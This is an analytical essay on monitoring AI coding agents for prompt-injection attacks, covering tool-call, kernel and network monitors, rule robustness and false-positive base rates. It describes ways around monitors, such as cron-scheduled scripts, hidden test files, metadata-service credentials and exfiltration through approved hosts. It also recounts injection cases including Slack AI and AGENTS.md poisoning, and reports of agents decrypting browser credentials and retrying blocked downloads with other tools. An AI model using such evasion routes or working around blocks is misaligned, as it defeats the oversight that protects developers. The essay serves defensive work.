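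If the technique is "read the credential file", only the first four rows count. The text rule has 1/4 implementation coverage and the rule on opening the file has 4/4. If the technique is "obtain a key to the cloud account", all six rows count, and coverage falls to 1/6 and 4/6. In the fifth row, the agent uses the metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine where programs can ask for temporary credentials, so it doesn't need the developer's file. In the last row, the test prints its settings when it fails, including the key, so the key enters the agent's context while the agent is doing exactly what the developer asked.

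A rule's robustness thus depends partly on how its author describes the outcome. It is easy to write a condition for "opens this file" and to cover all the ways of doing it, but the attacker wants the key, which may also be available from the metadata service. Access to that service needs its own rule. The default rules of Prempti, the Falco project's experimental tool for coding agents, treat such access as a separate threat, according to Grasso's *Introducing Prempti*.

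A file path can be a weak observable in one rule and a strong one in another, depending on who chose the path. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Observables Quick Search* places file paths at level 1, among the values that are trivial to change. That makes sense for a file that the attacker brings, since the attacker can call it anything. But the developer's cloud software reads the key from a particular path, so an attacker who wants the key must have the agent look for it there. By this reasoning, opening the credential file belongs near level 5 for the technique of reading that file. On Linux, the kernel can record the file being opened.

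The list of paths can still have gaps. For example, Magallon's sample rule would not match a key that a developer saved in a file called "notes.txt". A company can fill these gaps by searching its own machines for keys, which is easier than predicting how an attacker will phrase a prompt.

Besides naming the file, the rule has to establish that the process reading it belongs to an agent, so an attacker can evade the rule by defeating either condition. In Magallon's version, the agent runs in a container whose image name the company chose, which an attacker would find hard to change. On a developer's laptop, the monitor has to trace each process back to the program that started it. If the agent gets the machine's task scheduler to run the program that reads the file, a rule limited to processes descended from the agent may not fire. A rule covering every process except the few that need the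 key would avoid this problem, but the company would have to maintain the list of exceptions.

The other half of the attack, the connection to an unknown host, is easier to avoid. The attacker may need an outgoing connection to send the key to someone far away, but it doesn't have to go to an unknown host. A rule that lists known malicious hosts is near the bottom of Bianco's pyramid, because the attacker can get around it by registering a new domain. A rule that fires on any host outside an approved list is stronger, because the attacker must then send the data through an approved host. Researchers and attackers have both done this. EchoLeak used a domain that Microsoft had approved, and the SesameOp malware hid its traffic in an OpenAI service.

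### Prempti's pipe-to-shell rule

A rule can seem to describe an action while its condition depends on wording. Prempti checks Claude Code's tool calls before they run, and Grasso publishes one of its rules in full. The rule, "Deny pipe to shell", is for commands that pass text directly to a shell, which executes it. Many software projects offer such a command so that users can download and run an install script in one step. An attacker who gets an agent to do the same can run any program on the developer's machine.

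The rule requires the tool to be Bash, Claude Code's shell tool, and the command text to contain `| sh`, `| bash` or `| zsh`. The harmful outcome is that the machine runs a script from an untrusted source. An agent can also cause this by saving the script in one tool call and running it in another, or by passing it to a different interpreter, such as Python. Neither method needs any of the three strings, so of these three implementations, the rule covers only the direct pipe.

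The wording also makes the rule too broad. Read literally, the rule would block a developer's agent from running an ordinary check that a download is intact, because the command for that check contains `| sha256sum`, which starts with `| sh`.

On the scale of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), command text is at level 2 or 3, depending on whether the attacker brought the tool. CTID's *Definitions* explains why for scheduled tasks, where an attacker may not use the command line at all. Grasso's example shows that a rule about what an agent does can be as easy to avoid as a filter for suspicious phrases in a prompt. It would be unfair to judge Prempti by this example, because Grasso presents it mainly to show how to write a rule, and the default set has further rules against encoded programs and installations from known malicious hosts. Prempti works with the tool calls that the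 agent declares, so command text is much of what its rules can match. A system-call monitor could match the start of the shell itself.

### Tests and surveys of published rules

Elastic (2025) tested a rule of that kind against an attack on CUPS, the printing system on most Linux machines. In September 2024, a researcher disclosed flaws in CUPS that let an outsider run commands on these machines. Elastic ran a working demonstration of the attack on vulnerable machines in a test environment. The rule fires when foomatic-rip, a program that prepares documents for printing, starts a shell, and it caught all 33 attempts.

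The result supports matching the effect, because the rule doesn't depend on which commands the attacker runs once the shell has started. It is much weaker evidence about attacks in general. Elastic wrote the rules while studying the same demonstration, and it names only two scenarios: opening a remote-control connection with programs already on the machine, and downloading a program and running it. It doesn't explain how the 33 attempts differed. Even if they had been a random sample of future attacks, catching all 33 would not rule out a miss rate just under 9% at 95% confidence. If the attempts were repetitions of the two scenarios, the result is closer to 2 out of 2.

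SpecterOps' *Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient* (2024) raises this problem for detection tests generally. Different tools can carry out the same behaviour in different ways, so catching one tool is little evidence that a rule would catch another. For coding agents, a useful test of the credential-file rule would include each row of the table above rather than repeat the first row 33 times, which would add almost nothing.

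Surveys of existing rules suggest that many cover their techniques thinly. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues compared the October 2022 rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. Each set had at least one rule for between 48% and 55% of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. When they counted only the rules that Splunk and Elastic rated as high risk, coverage fell from 52% to 25% for Splunk and from 48% to 26% for Elastic.

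Even the higher figures overstate what the products can detect. Virkud and colleagues point out that a rule describes specific interactions on a machine, whereas a technique may have an unlimited number of procedures. They counted labels and ran no attacks, so they give no recall figures. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* similarly found, from 144 Windows security log rules written in Sigma, a common format for sharing rules between products, that a rule's ATT&CK label alone does not show how deep or how good its coverage is.

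Some techniques may have no convenient observable that covers all their variants. Of the 53 techniques for which none of the three products had a rule, Virkud and colleagues judged that 21 lacked an effective detection method. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, in which attackers use trusted programs already on the machine to run malicious code. That many rules would be expected if each trusted program needs its own, but the number could also reflect how much attention the technique gets. Coding agents resemble these trusted programs because a developer has installed them and they can start almost anything.

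The author of a detection rule can choose how broadly it matches. Two Carbon Black rules for NotPetya, a destructive piece of malware, both cover programs started by lsass.exe, the Windows process that handles logins. One fires on four programs known to be malicious. The other fires on any program except those on a list of known false alarms, so it also catches malicious programs that nobody has listed.

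## Where the monitor stands and what it can see

Even a rule that matches every way of reading the credential file raises no alert if the monitor didn't record the read. Premise 4 fails in such cases. The share of effects that the monitor records, *i* in the recall formula, depends mainly on where the company puts the monitor. The usual places are the harness, the operating system and the network.

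| Record | What it contains | How the agent can influence it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments, before the tool runs | By choosing a command that reveals little, or a route around the check | What a program does once it is running |
| System call | Program starts, file opens and connections on one machine | Hardly at all, unless it gains control of the kernel | The reason for an action, and anything on other machines |
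| Network | Hosts, times and amounts of data | By sending data through a familiar host | Local actions and encrypted content |

### Tool calls and Prempti

Prempti, which the Falco project released as an experiment in May 2026, checks an agent's tool calls. Before Claude Code carries out a call, a hook (a point where the harness runs outside code) passes on the tool's name, the command text or file path, and the session's working folder. Falco compares these details with its rules. In guardrails mode, the default, Prempti then allows the call, blocks it and tells the agent why, or asks the developer to decide. In monitor mode, it only logs what it would have done. Grasso recommends starting in monitor mode for a few sessions so that developers can adjust the rules to what their agent normally touches.

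One advantage of checking at this point is that the record exists before the action takes effect. The record also comes from the agent's own harness, so nobody has to work out whether an agent was responsible. It includes the project folder, so one of the default rules can prompt the developer about any file access outside that folder. Prempti needs no administrator rights and runs on Linux, macOS and Windows, although so far it supports only Claude Code.

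Prempti's main limit is that it checks only what the agent declares. Grasso gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious program, compiles it and runs it. Prempti records the compile command and `./main`, but nothing the program does afterwards. In the failing-test example, the agent could put the code that reads the cloud key into a test file and then run the project's tests, so the declared command would be the one the developer expected.

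Better text matching does not remove this limit. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, gives a version of Prempti's pipe-to-shell rule with seven strings instead of three. It catches a pipe typed without a space, for example, but still misses a script that the agent saves in one call and runs in the next.

Sysdig's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, says in Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* that an agent can misreport a tool call but cannot rewrite its interactions with the system. This needs some qualification for a hook like Prempti's, because the harness runs the same command that the hook passes on, so the model cannot declare one command and run another. A misled model can still choose a command whose effect is hard to tell from its text. Grasso also warns that a determined agent may find a path that the hook does not cover.

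In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many rule violations tool-call checks miss. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects, such as "run the tests before committing", and had an agent generate three violations of each. One used a direct tool call, one put the forbidden step in a script, and one hid it in a file that looked harmless to run. Three systems that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of the 114 violations. ActPlane, which applies the rules inside the Linux kernel, detected 77.2%. All the systems did about equally well on direct calls, but the three tool-call systems detected almost none of the hidden violations.

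The difference between direct and hidden violations is convincing because the same rules applied to both. The overall rates are less convincing because ActPlane's developers ran the test and chose to make two-thirds of the violations indirect. Real attacks may use direct calls more often, which would narrow the gap between the overall rates. The test also used violations of project rules rather than attacks, and ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sessions that followed the rules.

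### System calls and eBPF

eBPF lets an administrator attach a small checking program to a kernel event, such as the opening of a file. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel first analyses the program and rejects it unless the kernel can establish, for example, that the program's loops end and that it uses only valid memory. If the program passes, the kernel runs it each time the event occurs. The program can keep small amounts of information in tables and send records through a buffer to ordinary software such as Falco.

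An agent with a developer's normal rights cannot remove these checking programs, because Linux restricts who may load and attach them. Cui and colleagues state that this protection assumes the kernel and the software that loads the monitor are trustworthy, and that the attacker has not gained kernel-level rights. If a developer starts an agent with full administrator rights, these assumptions may no longer hold.

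Two figures from Sysdig support the general point that one declared action causes several system events. In the session Sysdig captured, the agent started a new shell for every command, and there were 64 program starts over five loops, or about 13 per loop. Sysdig later gave a figure of about seven processes for every action in an agent's log, Help Net Security reports. Both figures come from the vendor, and they are not directly comparable because the first describes a single session and the second comes without a sample size or a definition of an action. They also do not measure how many harmful events a tool-call log would miss, since most of the extra processes are probably harmless helpers.

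System-call monitors can also miss activity on their own machine. Agent-Warden, a research prototype, does not record reads from files that a program has mapped into its memory, or operations that go through io_uring, a Linux interface that lets programs queue many file and network operations at once. A rule on opening the credential file would still work for mapped files, because a program must open a file before mapping it. With io_uring, the monitor may miss the opening too, so a company should test whether its own monitor records io_uring operations.

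### Network records

A network monitor can run on separate equipment, where even an agent with administrator rights on the developer's machine cannot alter its records. It also covers machines that have no monitoring software installed. But it does not record when an agent reads a key, changes a file or deletes a folder.

The network record may not show when the agent obtains the key. Hernández and Lo Prete describe how a coding agent keeps a connection open to its model provider and returns each command's output over it. When the agent prints a credential file, the key travels to the provider over the same encrypted connection as source code and test results. The network record shows slightly more data going to a host that the agent contacts all day.

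A company can get more detail by placing a gateway between its agents and their MCP servers. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, compares this arrangement with the alternatives. The gateway can read the tool name and arguments in each call before forwarding it. It has no record of shell commands, local file access or web requests that do not go through MCP.

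### Which processes belong to an agent

The credential-file rule has to distinguish agents' processes from the developer's own cloud software, which opens the same file during normal work. This is easy with tool calls but takes some work with system calls, because the record lists a process and a program, and the program may be an ordinary one like Python.

Monitors solve most of this problem with process ancestry. On Linux, a process starts another program by copying itself and then replacing the copy with the new program. The monitor identifies the agent's main process, for example by its installation path, and marks it. Every process that a marked process creates also gets the mark. If Claude Code starts a shell and the shell starts Python, Python has the mark, so the rule can fire when Python opens the cloud key.

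The monitor should pass the mark from parent to child when a process starts. If it waits until a process opens the file to look up its ancestors, a shell between that process and the agent may already have exited. Linux then gives the shell's children a new parent, often a system service, and the monitor can no longer trace them to the agent.

A monitor that identifies an agent's processes by their ancestry misses those that the agent starts through a task scheduler. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) staged an attack that exploits this in *AgentLoupe*. The agent writes a script and schedules it with cron, the standard Linux scheduler. When cron later runs the script, perhaps hours after the agent has exited, the script opens a connection that gives the attacker a shell on the machine.

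AgentLoupe handles this by marking files too. When a marked process writes a file, the file gets the mark, and so does any process that later opens or runs it. In the test, following the marks led from the attacker's connection back to the exchange with the model that had produced the script. Agent-Warden uses a similar method and reconstructed the expected chain in all 120 runs of a prepared scenario. These tests show that the method can work, but repeating one scenario 120 times gives little idea of how it would do on others.

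Marking files also makes "belongs to an agent" much less precise. A coding agent writes source files constantly, and any compiler, editor or backup program that opens one would receive the mark. If the backup program then copies the cloud key, a rule meant for agents could fire. AgentLoupe limits the spread by giving each new prompt its own mark and by not passing marks between sessions, though it keeps a record of the link. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often marks are applied wrongly or missed.

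### Connecting events to their purpose

Even with the right process identified, a system-call record contains little about why the agent acted. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent writing a script to analyse data and a hijacked agent writing malware both appear as a process writing to a file. Errico observes that a connection in the record could be carrying an email or a database query. He concludes that kernel monitoring alone can enforce unconditional bans, such as on access to certain paths, but cannot judge whether an action fits the user's request.

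That conclusion weakens outcome rules less than it may seem to, because most of them prohibit an action outright. The credential-file rule, for example, applies regardless of the task, which lowers its precision more than its recall.

AgentSight tries to recover the purpose by joining two records. One eBPF program copies the traffic between the agent and its model at the point where the machine encrypts or decrypts it, so the text is readable. Another records program starts, file opens and connections. AgentSight then links a system event to a reply from the model on the basis of three clues:

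- The process descends from the agent.
- The event follows the reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, address or command from the reply appears in the event.

A second language model reads and assesses the combined log. The system takes the text from the encryption library, so the agent needs no changes, but somebody has to find the right function in each agent's library.

AgentSight was tested in three case studies, only one of which involved an attack. In that one, an agent was asked to download and build a project whose README pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model classified them as an attack with high confidence because the actions did not fit the stated goal. The other two case studies were about performance. In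 one, an agent kept repeating a failing web search, and in the other, six agents delayed one another by locking shared files. The detected attack shows that the records can be joined, but a single case gives no detection rate, and there was no test of how often the second model would raise an alarm over harmless work.

The half-second time window is a weakness because a scheduled job that runs an hour later falls outside it. Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe mainly to address this. They also tested it on a form of context poisoning. In one session, an agent wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and in a later session an ordinary request set off a shell command. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the file. Like AgentSight, AgentLoupe is supported only by case studies, and it has two.

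Monitoring appears to slow agents only modestly. AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 3.4% when it studied a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project, an average of 2.9% over three runs of each task. On a different machine, Bao and colleagues measured slowdowns of 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight and 4.5% to 8.0% for AgentLoupe. Agents spend much of their time waiting for the model, which helps keep the slowdown small.

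Sysdig has since moved towards joining records as well. Its newer product, AI Defense, records system calls and also collects tool names, arguments and MCP servers from inside the harness. Degioanni suggests treating a disagreement between the two records as a detection in itself. That rule would help with the malicious test file, where the agent declares a test run and a process then opens a cloud key. But "disagreement" would need careful definition if every declared action normally produces seven processes.

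### Actions on other people's computers

All the monitors described so far need access to the agent's machine or its network. Errico notes that customers of services such as ChatGPT, Claude.ai and Microsoft Copilot control neither and cannot change the code. He proposes that, before each tool call, the vendor consult a policy service chosen by the customer and wait for its answer. The customer would still have to trust the vendor to do this for every tool.

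When a remote tool server is hostile, the agent still runs on the developer's machine. If the agent passes the cloud key to the server as an argument, the tool-call record contains both the key and the tool's name. The system-call record shows only encrypted data sent over an existing connection. Tool calls are therefore the better place to monitor for this attack, although an agent can hide more from a tool-call monitor in other attacks.

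Agents can also do harm through legitimate online services. For example, a misled agent might use the developer's saved login to make a private code repository public. On the developer's machine, this looks like an ordinary connection to the code-hosting company. The change happens on the company's servers, and the best record of it is the company's audit log, if customers can read it. Outcome rules don't have to use system calls, so a defender could write one for that log, such as an alert whenever a repository becomes public.

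| What happens | Tool-call record | System-call record | Network record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs a test file that reads the key | The test command | The key file opening | Nothing unusual |
| The agent passes the key to a remote tool | The key, as an argument | Encrypted data to a known server | Encrypted data to a known server |
| The agent makes a repository public | The command or tool, if it is explicit | A connection to the service | A connection to the service |
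| A hosted assistant reads private data | Only the vendor has it | Only the vendor has it | Only the vendor has it |

A recent attack on Claude's web-fetching tool shows that even a well-placed monitor may have little to record. Willison (2026) describes a hostile site that showed alphabetical links for the assistant to follow only to visitors identifying themselves as Claude. The attack extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. Each request on its own was an ordinary visit to a web page, and a monitor on the user's computer would have recorded the visits only if the tool ran there.

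The effect on recall can be large. If half of harmful effects occur on computers where the company has no monitor and no access to logs, *i* cannot exceed 50%, however good the monitoring is on the other half. A company can estimate this limit by listing its agents and tools and where each one runs.

### The Slack AI case

Hernández and Lo Prete claim that every attack they cite ends in system-call activity. Slack AI is a hard test of this claim because it runs on the provider's servers. Readers can check the claim step by step against the original account of the attack, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* from August 2024.

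A user stores an access key in a private Slack channel. An attacker, who belongs to the same workspace but cannot read that channel, creates a public channel and posts an instruction in it. When the user asks Slack AI for the key, the assistant retrieves both messages, because its search includes public channels the user has never joined. It follows the instruction and replies with an error message and a link labeled "click here to reauthenticate". The link's address contains the key, so if the user clicks it, the key is sent to the attacker's web server.

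On the user's computer, the only unusual event is a connection from a browser or the Slack application to the attacker's site, which a rule limited to agents would not cover. A rule that flags connections to unknown hosts from any program might detect it, but that would be a conventional network rule that doesn't depend on monitoring agents.

Moving the monitor to Slack's servers would not help much. The user was allowed to see the key and had asked for it, so retrieving it was the correct action. The harm came from the text of the reply. An investigator would also have trouble finding the cause, because the reply cited only the private channel, not the attacker's message.

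The claim about system calls is literally true, since a connection does take place once the user clicks, but Sysdig's agent rules could not have detected this attack. Hernández and Lo Prete present the case as evidence that attackers already exploit the pattern, although it was a demonstration by researchers. Slack at first called PromptArmor's evidence insufficient, then announced a fix the day after the firm published it, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

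The appendix to Hernández and Lo Prete's article lists three other cases. In one, a Google document was used to plant instructions in the memory of ChatGPT, again a hosted assistant. Another, the SesameOp malware, did not depend on misleading an agent. The attack on Cursor is the only case in which a misled agent ran a harmful command on a machine that the victim could have monitored.

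## When harmless and hostile actions look the same

A monitor on the Cursor user's machine could have recorded the disguised command, the read of the configuration file and the outgoing connection. An analyst would still have had to tell these records apart from those Cursor leaves in normal use. Premise 5 is that this is possible because harmful effects and permitted work leave different records. Where the premise is false, a rule can still catch every attack, but it also flags permitted work, and nobody can tell from the records which alerts are attacks.

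The premise is strongest for agents with a narrow job. The agent that sorted issues for Cline had no reason to open a cloud key, so a record of it opening one would have been good evidence of an attack. A general-purpose coding agent often has a reason to open one. In the failing-test example, the test might fail because it can't log in to the cloud account, and the agent may then open the key file to check it, as a human programmer would. The process, the file and the system call are the same as when the agent opens the key file because it is following instructions in the attacker's passage.

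### Ambiguous actions

An action is ambiguous if its record does not show whether it was hostile or harmless. The term comes from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID). Its *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) defines an ambiguous technique as one "whose observable characteristics are insufficient to determine intent". Its example is looking up a computer's network settings, which intruders do to learn how the network is laid out and administrators do routinely. Attackers know that such actions attract little attention, and many use programs already on the machine, which is called living off the land.

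A flowchart in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Context to Determine Intent* helps an analyst decide whether a record is ambiguous. The analyst checks whether the intruder brought a tool, whether somebody used a tool in a way its makers did not intend, and whether the user had legitimate access. These checks help least when an agent has been misled, because the agent uses the developer's own programs in the normal way and with the developer's rights. The flowchart puts intruders with stolen logins in the same branch as legitimate users, and an attacker who misleads an agent doesn't need to steal a login.

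The prompt text may clarify an action that is ambiguous in the system-call record. CTID recommends adding context about likely attackers, neighbouring actions or details of the action itself. A rule that fires whenever an agent process opens the key file uses none of this context.

### Why robust rules are often noisy

Adams and colleagues call a rule accurate if it has few false positives and few false negatives, and robust if it stays accurate as attackers change their methods. By that definition, a robust rule is also precise. In practice, defenders often have to trade precision against robustness, because an observable that attackers can't avoid producing is often one that ordinary users can't avoid either.

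In the scheduled-task example, monitoring the two registry keys detects tasks however they are created, including routine ones from Microsoft Office and Adobe software. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense therefore bases its final rule on event 4698, which covers fewer cases but produces fewer false alarms, and adds exclusions for known harmless tasks. It recommends excluding these tasks by the command Windows runs rather than by name, since an attacker can give a task any name.

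A rule against agents reading the credential file also fires on routine deployments. When a developer asks an agent to deploy a program, the agent starts the developer's cloud software, which opens the file. A monitor that follows process ancestry attributes that read to the agent.

### One week of Sophos data

*When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security vendor Sophos, gives some idea of how often ordinary agents do what attackers do. Sophos examined seven days of June 2026 records from its behavioural detection engine on customers' Windows machines. It took the rules that fired on processes started by coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and sorted them by ATT&CK tactic. Some rules block the action, and others, which Sophos calls silent, only log it.

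| Blocking rules | Share | Silent rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | Evasion of defences | 38.5% |
| Execution | 28.8% | Command and control | 34.0% |
| "Disrupt" | 4.1% | Execution | 11.1% |
| All others | 10.9% | All others | 16.4% |

Sophos counted machines, so an agent that triggered a rule a hundred times on one laptop counts the same as one that triggered it once. "Disrupt" is Sophos's category for a mode in which its software reacts to a suspected attack. In every such case that Sophos examined, the agent had tried to run a program that few other customers use, and none of the programs appeared malicious. Command and control normally means the traffic an intruder uses to direct a captured machine. Sophos attributes the agents' silent hits to network calls, new processes and command lines that happen to resemble an attacker's.

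Within credential access, the most frequently triggered blocking rule accounted for 42.6% of the hits. It fires when a process decrypts a web browser's saved credentials through the Data Protection API, a Windows service that decrypts a user's secrets for programs running under that user's account. Some of these hits came from GStack, a widely used pack of skills for coding agents. To let an agent operate a browser, one of its skills runs a PowerShell script that decrypts the browser's saved data. Sophos shows a case in which Claude Code used this skill and judges the activity almost certainly harmless, but malware that steals browser logins performs the same decryption.

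In a less clear case, Claude Code shut down the running browser, started a Python script that read the browser's credential stores, and ran a command that lists the logins saved in Windows. The developer had started Claude Code with permission prompts switched off, using one of the flags that Sysdig's fourth rule checks for. Sophos says the listing command alone would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call, but does not determine whether the activity was malicious.

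In the most striking example, Codex tried to download an installer from python.org, Python's official site, using certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates that can also fetch files. Sophos blocked the attempt. Codex tried again one second later with a different output path, and ten minutes after that with several other variations. It then switched to bitsadmin, another built-in program that can download files, and another rule blocked that. Changing tools after a block used to suggest a human intruder, because a simple malicious script would have failed and stopped. Each block also prompted the agent to try something else, so one harmless download set off a series of alerts.

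The oldest rule in the analysis is more than five years old and looks for PowerShell commands that assemble text in a roundabout way, a technique malware authors used to hide what a command would do. Agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting, and Sophos has already had to narrow the rule. In the last case, Cursor ran a script that tried to place a file in the Windows startup folder, whose contents run at every login. The file's name suggested a conversion program, but Sophos could not tell what it was for without the file's contents.

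Only some of these examples count against outcome rules. The download rules matched particular programs, and the old rule matched a style of writing. An outcome rule that fired on programs from unapproved hosts would have ignored a download from python.org if the company had approved the site. But decrypting browser credentials and adding a startup file are effects on the system, much like those Sysdig's approach relies on. Since credential access makes up more than half of the blocking hits, better-written rules would remove only part of the problem.

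The data cannot show how large the problem is. They cover one week, one vendor's customers and one operating system, and Sophos itself calls the shift small so far. The percentages are shares of the machines where a rule fired. Sophos does not report how many machines ran an agent without incident or how many sessions there were, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate per session. It also does not give the counts behind the percentages. The blocking shares of 56.2%, 28.8% and 4.1% could come from a total as small as 73 (41, 21 and 3), but many larger totals would fit too.

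### Falco's default rules on agent sessions

A controlled test can measure a detector's false-positive rate, at least for the sessions tested. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded the system calls of 4,047 agent sessions in containers, some harmless and some with one of 17 kinds of attack. They then applied the Falco default rules that could work with these recordings. At least one rule fired in every session, so recall and the false-positive rate were both 100%.

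| Rule | Harmless sessions | Attack sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted program reads a sensitive file | 100% | 100% |
| Program creates a hidden file | 99.9% | 100% |
| Untrusted program starts a shell | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Connection to an unusual port | 4.6% | 13.4% |

These Falco rules were written for servers, where a new shell is unusual. Claude Code routinely starts shells for its tool calls and writes hidden temporary files. It also opens `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's accounts, while loading its software libraries, which triggered the rule for reading sensitive files. The unusual-port rule distinguished attacks from harmless activity somewhat, but most attacks did not trigger it.

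King and colleagues did not test Sysdig's rules for agents. The 100% figure does not apply to a rule limited to cloud and SSH keys, because such a rule would not fire on `/etc/passwd`. The result counts more strongly against Hernández and Lo Prete's expectation that older Falco rules for data theft will work on agents unchanged.

System calls can still help distinguish attacks from ordinary work. King and colleagues also trained models on the same recordings and measured how often a model scored a random attack higher than a random harmless session, where guessing would give 50%. Counting how many Falco rules fired gave about 57%, while models that used only system calls reached between 73% and 92% on attack families absent from their training. On the measures that helped most, a typical attack session looked like a typical harmless one, and the differences were in the extremes. Premise 5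 therefore seems false for many single events and partly true for whole sessions.

### The base rate

Even a rule that separates the two groups well can have poor precision if attacks are rare. Take some invented figures. A company's agents read sensitive files 100,000 times in a month, and 10 of those reads are hostile. A rule catches 99% of the hostile reads and wrongly fires on 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so its precision is

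9.9 / (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 1%.

The table keeps recall at 99% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 999.9 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9.9 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 9.9 | 1.0 | 91% |

Perfect recall would add only a tenth of an alert to each row, so the number of alerts depends almost entirely on how often the rule fires on harmless reads.

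Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that when intrusions are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. For a small office network, he assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions that affected ten records each. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also warned that broadening a pattern to catch more variations of an attack increases the risk of false alarms. This risk applies to robust rules, which are deliberately broad. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. Agents fit that expectation because they start many programs for a single request.

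Tests that include too many bad cases can make a detector's alerts look more reliable than they would be in use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) evaluates a detector of failed agent runs on a set where 87% of runs had failed. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that had actually failed, was at least 97%. At the setting that caught 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs, precision would fall to 25% if one run in 20 failed, and to 6% if one in 100 did. The same arithmetic applies to detecting attacks, though this detector was tested on failures.

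The trained models of King and colleagues have the same problem. In tests with hostile tool servers, their best model for system calls caught 82% of attacks while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the other sessions. If one session in 1,000 were an attack and 1% of the others were flagged, fewer than one alert in ten would be real.

A false-positive rate of 1% is also too low an estimate for the credential-file rule. Magallon's sample version fires every time an agent reads a listed file, harmless or not, so its false-positive rate is 100% and its precision equals the share of those reads that are hostile. With the invented figures, that share is 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%.

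A company can raise the share of flagged reads that are hostile without changing the rule. Suppose it gives its agents their own limited cloud keys, stored elsewhere, and tells developers not to let agents use the old ones. If harmless reads of the old key files fall from 99,990 a month to 90 and the 10 hostile reads continue, the rule's precision rises from 0.01% to 10%. It rises because harmless reads are less common, even though the record of each read is no more informative than before.

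### Actions that are risky whoever starts them

Sophos answers the complaint about false alarms differently, arguing that some rules should keep firing on agents. It says the rule on browser credentials should have fired even though the agent was probably automating a browser for its user. Decrypting the credentials exposes logins to the agent, and an agent can be misled later in the same session. A developer may not have known that the browser skill decrypted them.

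This is a good reason to report an action, but it does not make the alert evidence of an attack. It also applies to some actions much more than others. An agent that uses an unusual program to download Python has created little risk, but one that has decrypted every saved login has created a risk even if nothing else happens.

The Hacker News (2026), in its report on the analysis, similarly recommends keeping the credential rules and narrowing the noisy execution rules, for example by making exceptions for processes started by `claude.exe` or `cursor.exe`, for the agent's working folder or for downloads from reputable sites. The exception for an agent's processes has a serious flaw. If an attacker misleads Claude Code into running a harmful program, the exception covers that program because it really is a child of `claude.exe`. This is true even though an outside intruder would find the excluded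 behavior hard to imitate, which is what the Center for Threat-Informed Defense asks of an exclusion. An exception for reputable download sites would have allowed Codex's blocked attempts and kept the rule in force for unknown hosts.

### Was it an attack, and was it allowed?

An analyst reviewing an alert can ask whether an attacker caused the action and, separately, whether the company permits it. The answers can differ, as when an agent reads a cloud key.

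| Why the agent read the key | The company permits it | The company forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's task required it | Ordinary work | Breach of policy, no attack |
| An attacker's passage asked for it | Attack, no breach of policy | Attack and breach of policy |

A rule's precision depends on whether its alerts are meant to detect policy breaches or attacks. If a company forbids agents to read cloud keys and the rule fires on 100 reads, 10 of them hostile, its precision is 100% for breaches and 10% for attacks. Hernández and Lo Prete do not specify which of the two their high-confidence indicators are meant to detect, and their rules for installing an agent and for switching off its permission prompts make sense mainly as policy checks. Axelsson used the name "policy detection" for any method in which the defender decides beforehand which behaviour is undesirable, and outcome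 rules fit that definition.

Analysts already make this distinction when they sort alerts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. Most of what participants regarded as false positives were true alarms with a legitimate explanation. Here the rule matched what its author intended, so rewriting its condition may not help. The study reports people's impressions, so the 99% in its title should not be taken as a measured rate. It also covers security tools in general, not AI agents specifically.

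*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that uses language models to review more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Analysts labelled 34% of its alerts as true, 17% as true but not malicious and 49% as false. Most of the 17% came from Uber's own security testers, who had permission to carry out attacks. The most common true alerts were for passwords and keys shared outside the company by accident, so the share of alerts that exposed a real attack must be lower than 34%, though Li and colleagues don't report it. Many of the false alerts were long, harmless sessions that the system passed to a human as a precaution.

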